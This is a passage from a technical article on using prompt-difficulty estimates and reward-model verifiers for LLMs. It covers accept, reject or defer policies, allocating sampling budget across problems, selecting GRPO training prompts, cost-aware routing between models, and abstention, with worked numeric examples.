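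Tao and colleagues tested fixed cutoffs with AceMath-7B-RM on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. A cutoff of 1 kept 92 percent of the correct answers but also 46 percent of the incorrect ones. Raising it to 7 reduced these figures to 62 and 18 percent. In another test, the same reward model ranked answers within a group fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.79. The two tests used different problems, so prompt constants may be only part of the reason the fixed cutoffs performed poorly.

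A third use is deciding whether to trust an answer or pay for a better check, such as human review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that if a verifier is calibrated, the best policy needs only two cutoffs. The system accepts answers that score above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest for the better check.

Difficulty information helps a system decide whether to accept, reject or check an answer. Suppose a check carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong acceptance or rejection carries a penalty of 4. If a verifier gives every answer 0.5, accepting or rejecting would carry an average penalty of 2, so the system checks everything, for a penalty of 1 per answer. With the difficulty-only scorer, the system can accept everything on easy prompts and reject everything on hard ones. It is wrong one time in ten on each kind of prompt,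 so the average penalty is 0.4 per answer.

However, the average doesn't show which prompts the mistakes occur on. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, this policy accepts 10 percent of all wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of all correct ones. But it accepts every wrong answer to an easy prompt and rejects every correct answer to a hard one. Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that keeps both error rates below chosen limits without assuming that the verifier is calibrated. Those limits apply to the whole stream of queries, so a user who asks only hard questions could still see most correct answers rejected.

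### Where difficulty is the useful part

For some decisions, a developer needs to know how hard a prompt is and has no particular answer to judge. One is how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. The obvious rule is to give harder problems more attempts, but Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows that this can be wasteful. If a problem has pass rate $p$ and the developer has already planned $k$ attempts, one more attempt adds

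$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the chance of solving it. This is the chance that the first $k$ attempts fail and the next one succeeds. It is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. After 15 attempts, another one adds about 2.4 percentage points on a problem with a pass rate of 1/16, but only 0.1 points on a problem with a pass rate of 0.001, and almost nothing on one with a pass rate of 0.5.

Bae tested this with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, on 128 competition problems with an average of 16 attempts each. An exact checker removed each problem once the model had solved it. The model solved 14 percent of the problems when it attempted the unsolved ones in turn, and 27 percent when the selection favoured problems that a related model had solved more often.

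The difficulty estimates have to fit the model, though. Difficulty ratings by much stronger language models added at most 1.7 points for the Pythia models. On an easier set of problems, the same method lowered the share solved by up to 4.2 points when it relied fully on another model's record. The checker also has to be reliable. The gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5 percent of wrong answers, because each false acceptance removes an unsolved problem from the pool. A difficulty estimate can therefore help decide where to direct attempts, but a reliable checker is still needed to judge whether they succeeded.

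If no past results exist, the developer can estimate difficulty from a few initial answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) first samples the same number of answers to every question, then uses the rest of the budget on questions where those answers disagree. Easy questions therefore get fewer attempts, but so do questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

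Difficulty estimates can also help choose training prompts, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a linear predictor to estimate success rates from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. At each step, the predictor scored 24 candidate prompts, and the model trained on the six with predicted success rates closest to one half, plus two random ones. With the same number of generated tokens, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another. Choosing at random from the same candidates didn't reproduce the gains.

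These gains are modest. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. The predictor also has to keep up with the model, because prompts get easier as training goes on. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests a predictor designed to anticipate the next update. It raised average accuracy on arithmetic puzzles to 65.4 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for random selection and 61.9 percent for an earlier predictor without this feature.

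A third use is routing, which means choosing a model for each prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, made up of two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Each probe predicted that option's chance of success, and the router chose the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda \hat c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance, $\hat c_i$ is the option's average cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70 percent less money.

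Difficulty that all the models share cancels in this comparison, just as the prompt constant does in best-of-N. The router needs to identify the prompts that are hard for the cheap model but not for the expensive one. Sometimes predictions are unnecessary. On GSM8K, one of the 7-billion-parameter models was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about a seventh of the cost, so a developer could have used it for every prompt.

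A system can also use difficulty to decide when to abstain. In the filtering example, either score would let the system show 1,000 of the 2,000 answers and withhold the rest. With the true probability, which takes the base rate into account, 90 percent of the answers shown would be correct, compared with 75 percent for the evidence alone. The lack of answers to hard prompts was a defect in training data, but users would want a system to decline questions it will probably get wrong. A system that uses difficulty alone can decline before it writes an answer, which saves computation, but it can't warn the user about the 100 wrong answers to easy prompts unless it also uses the evidence in the answers. Raising the cutoff on the true probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave 700 answers, of which 96 percent would be correct.
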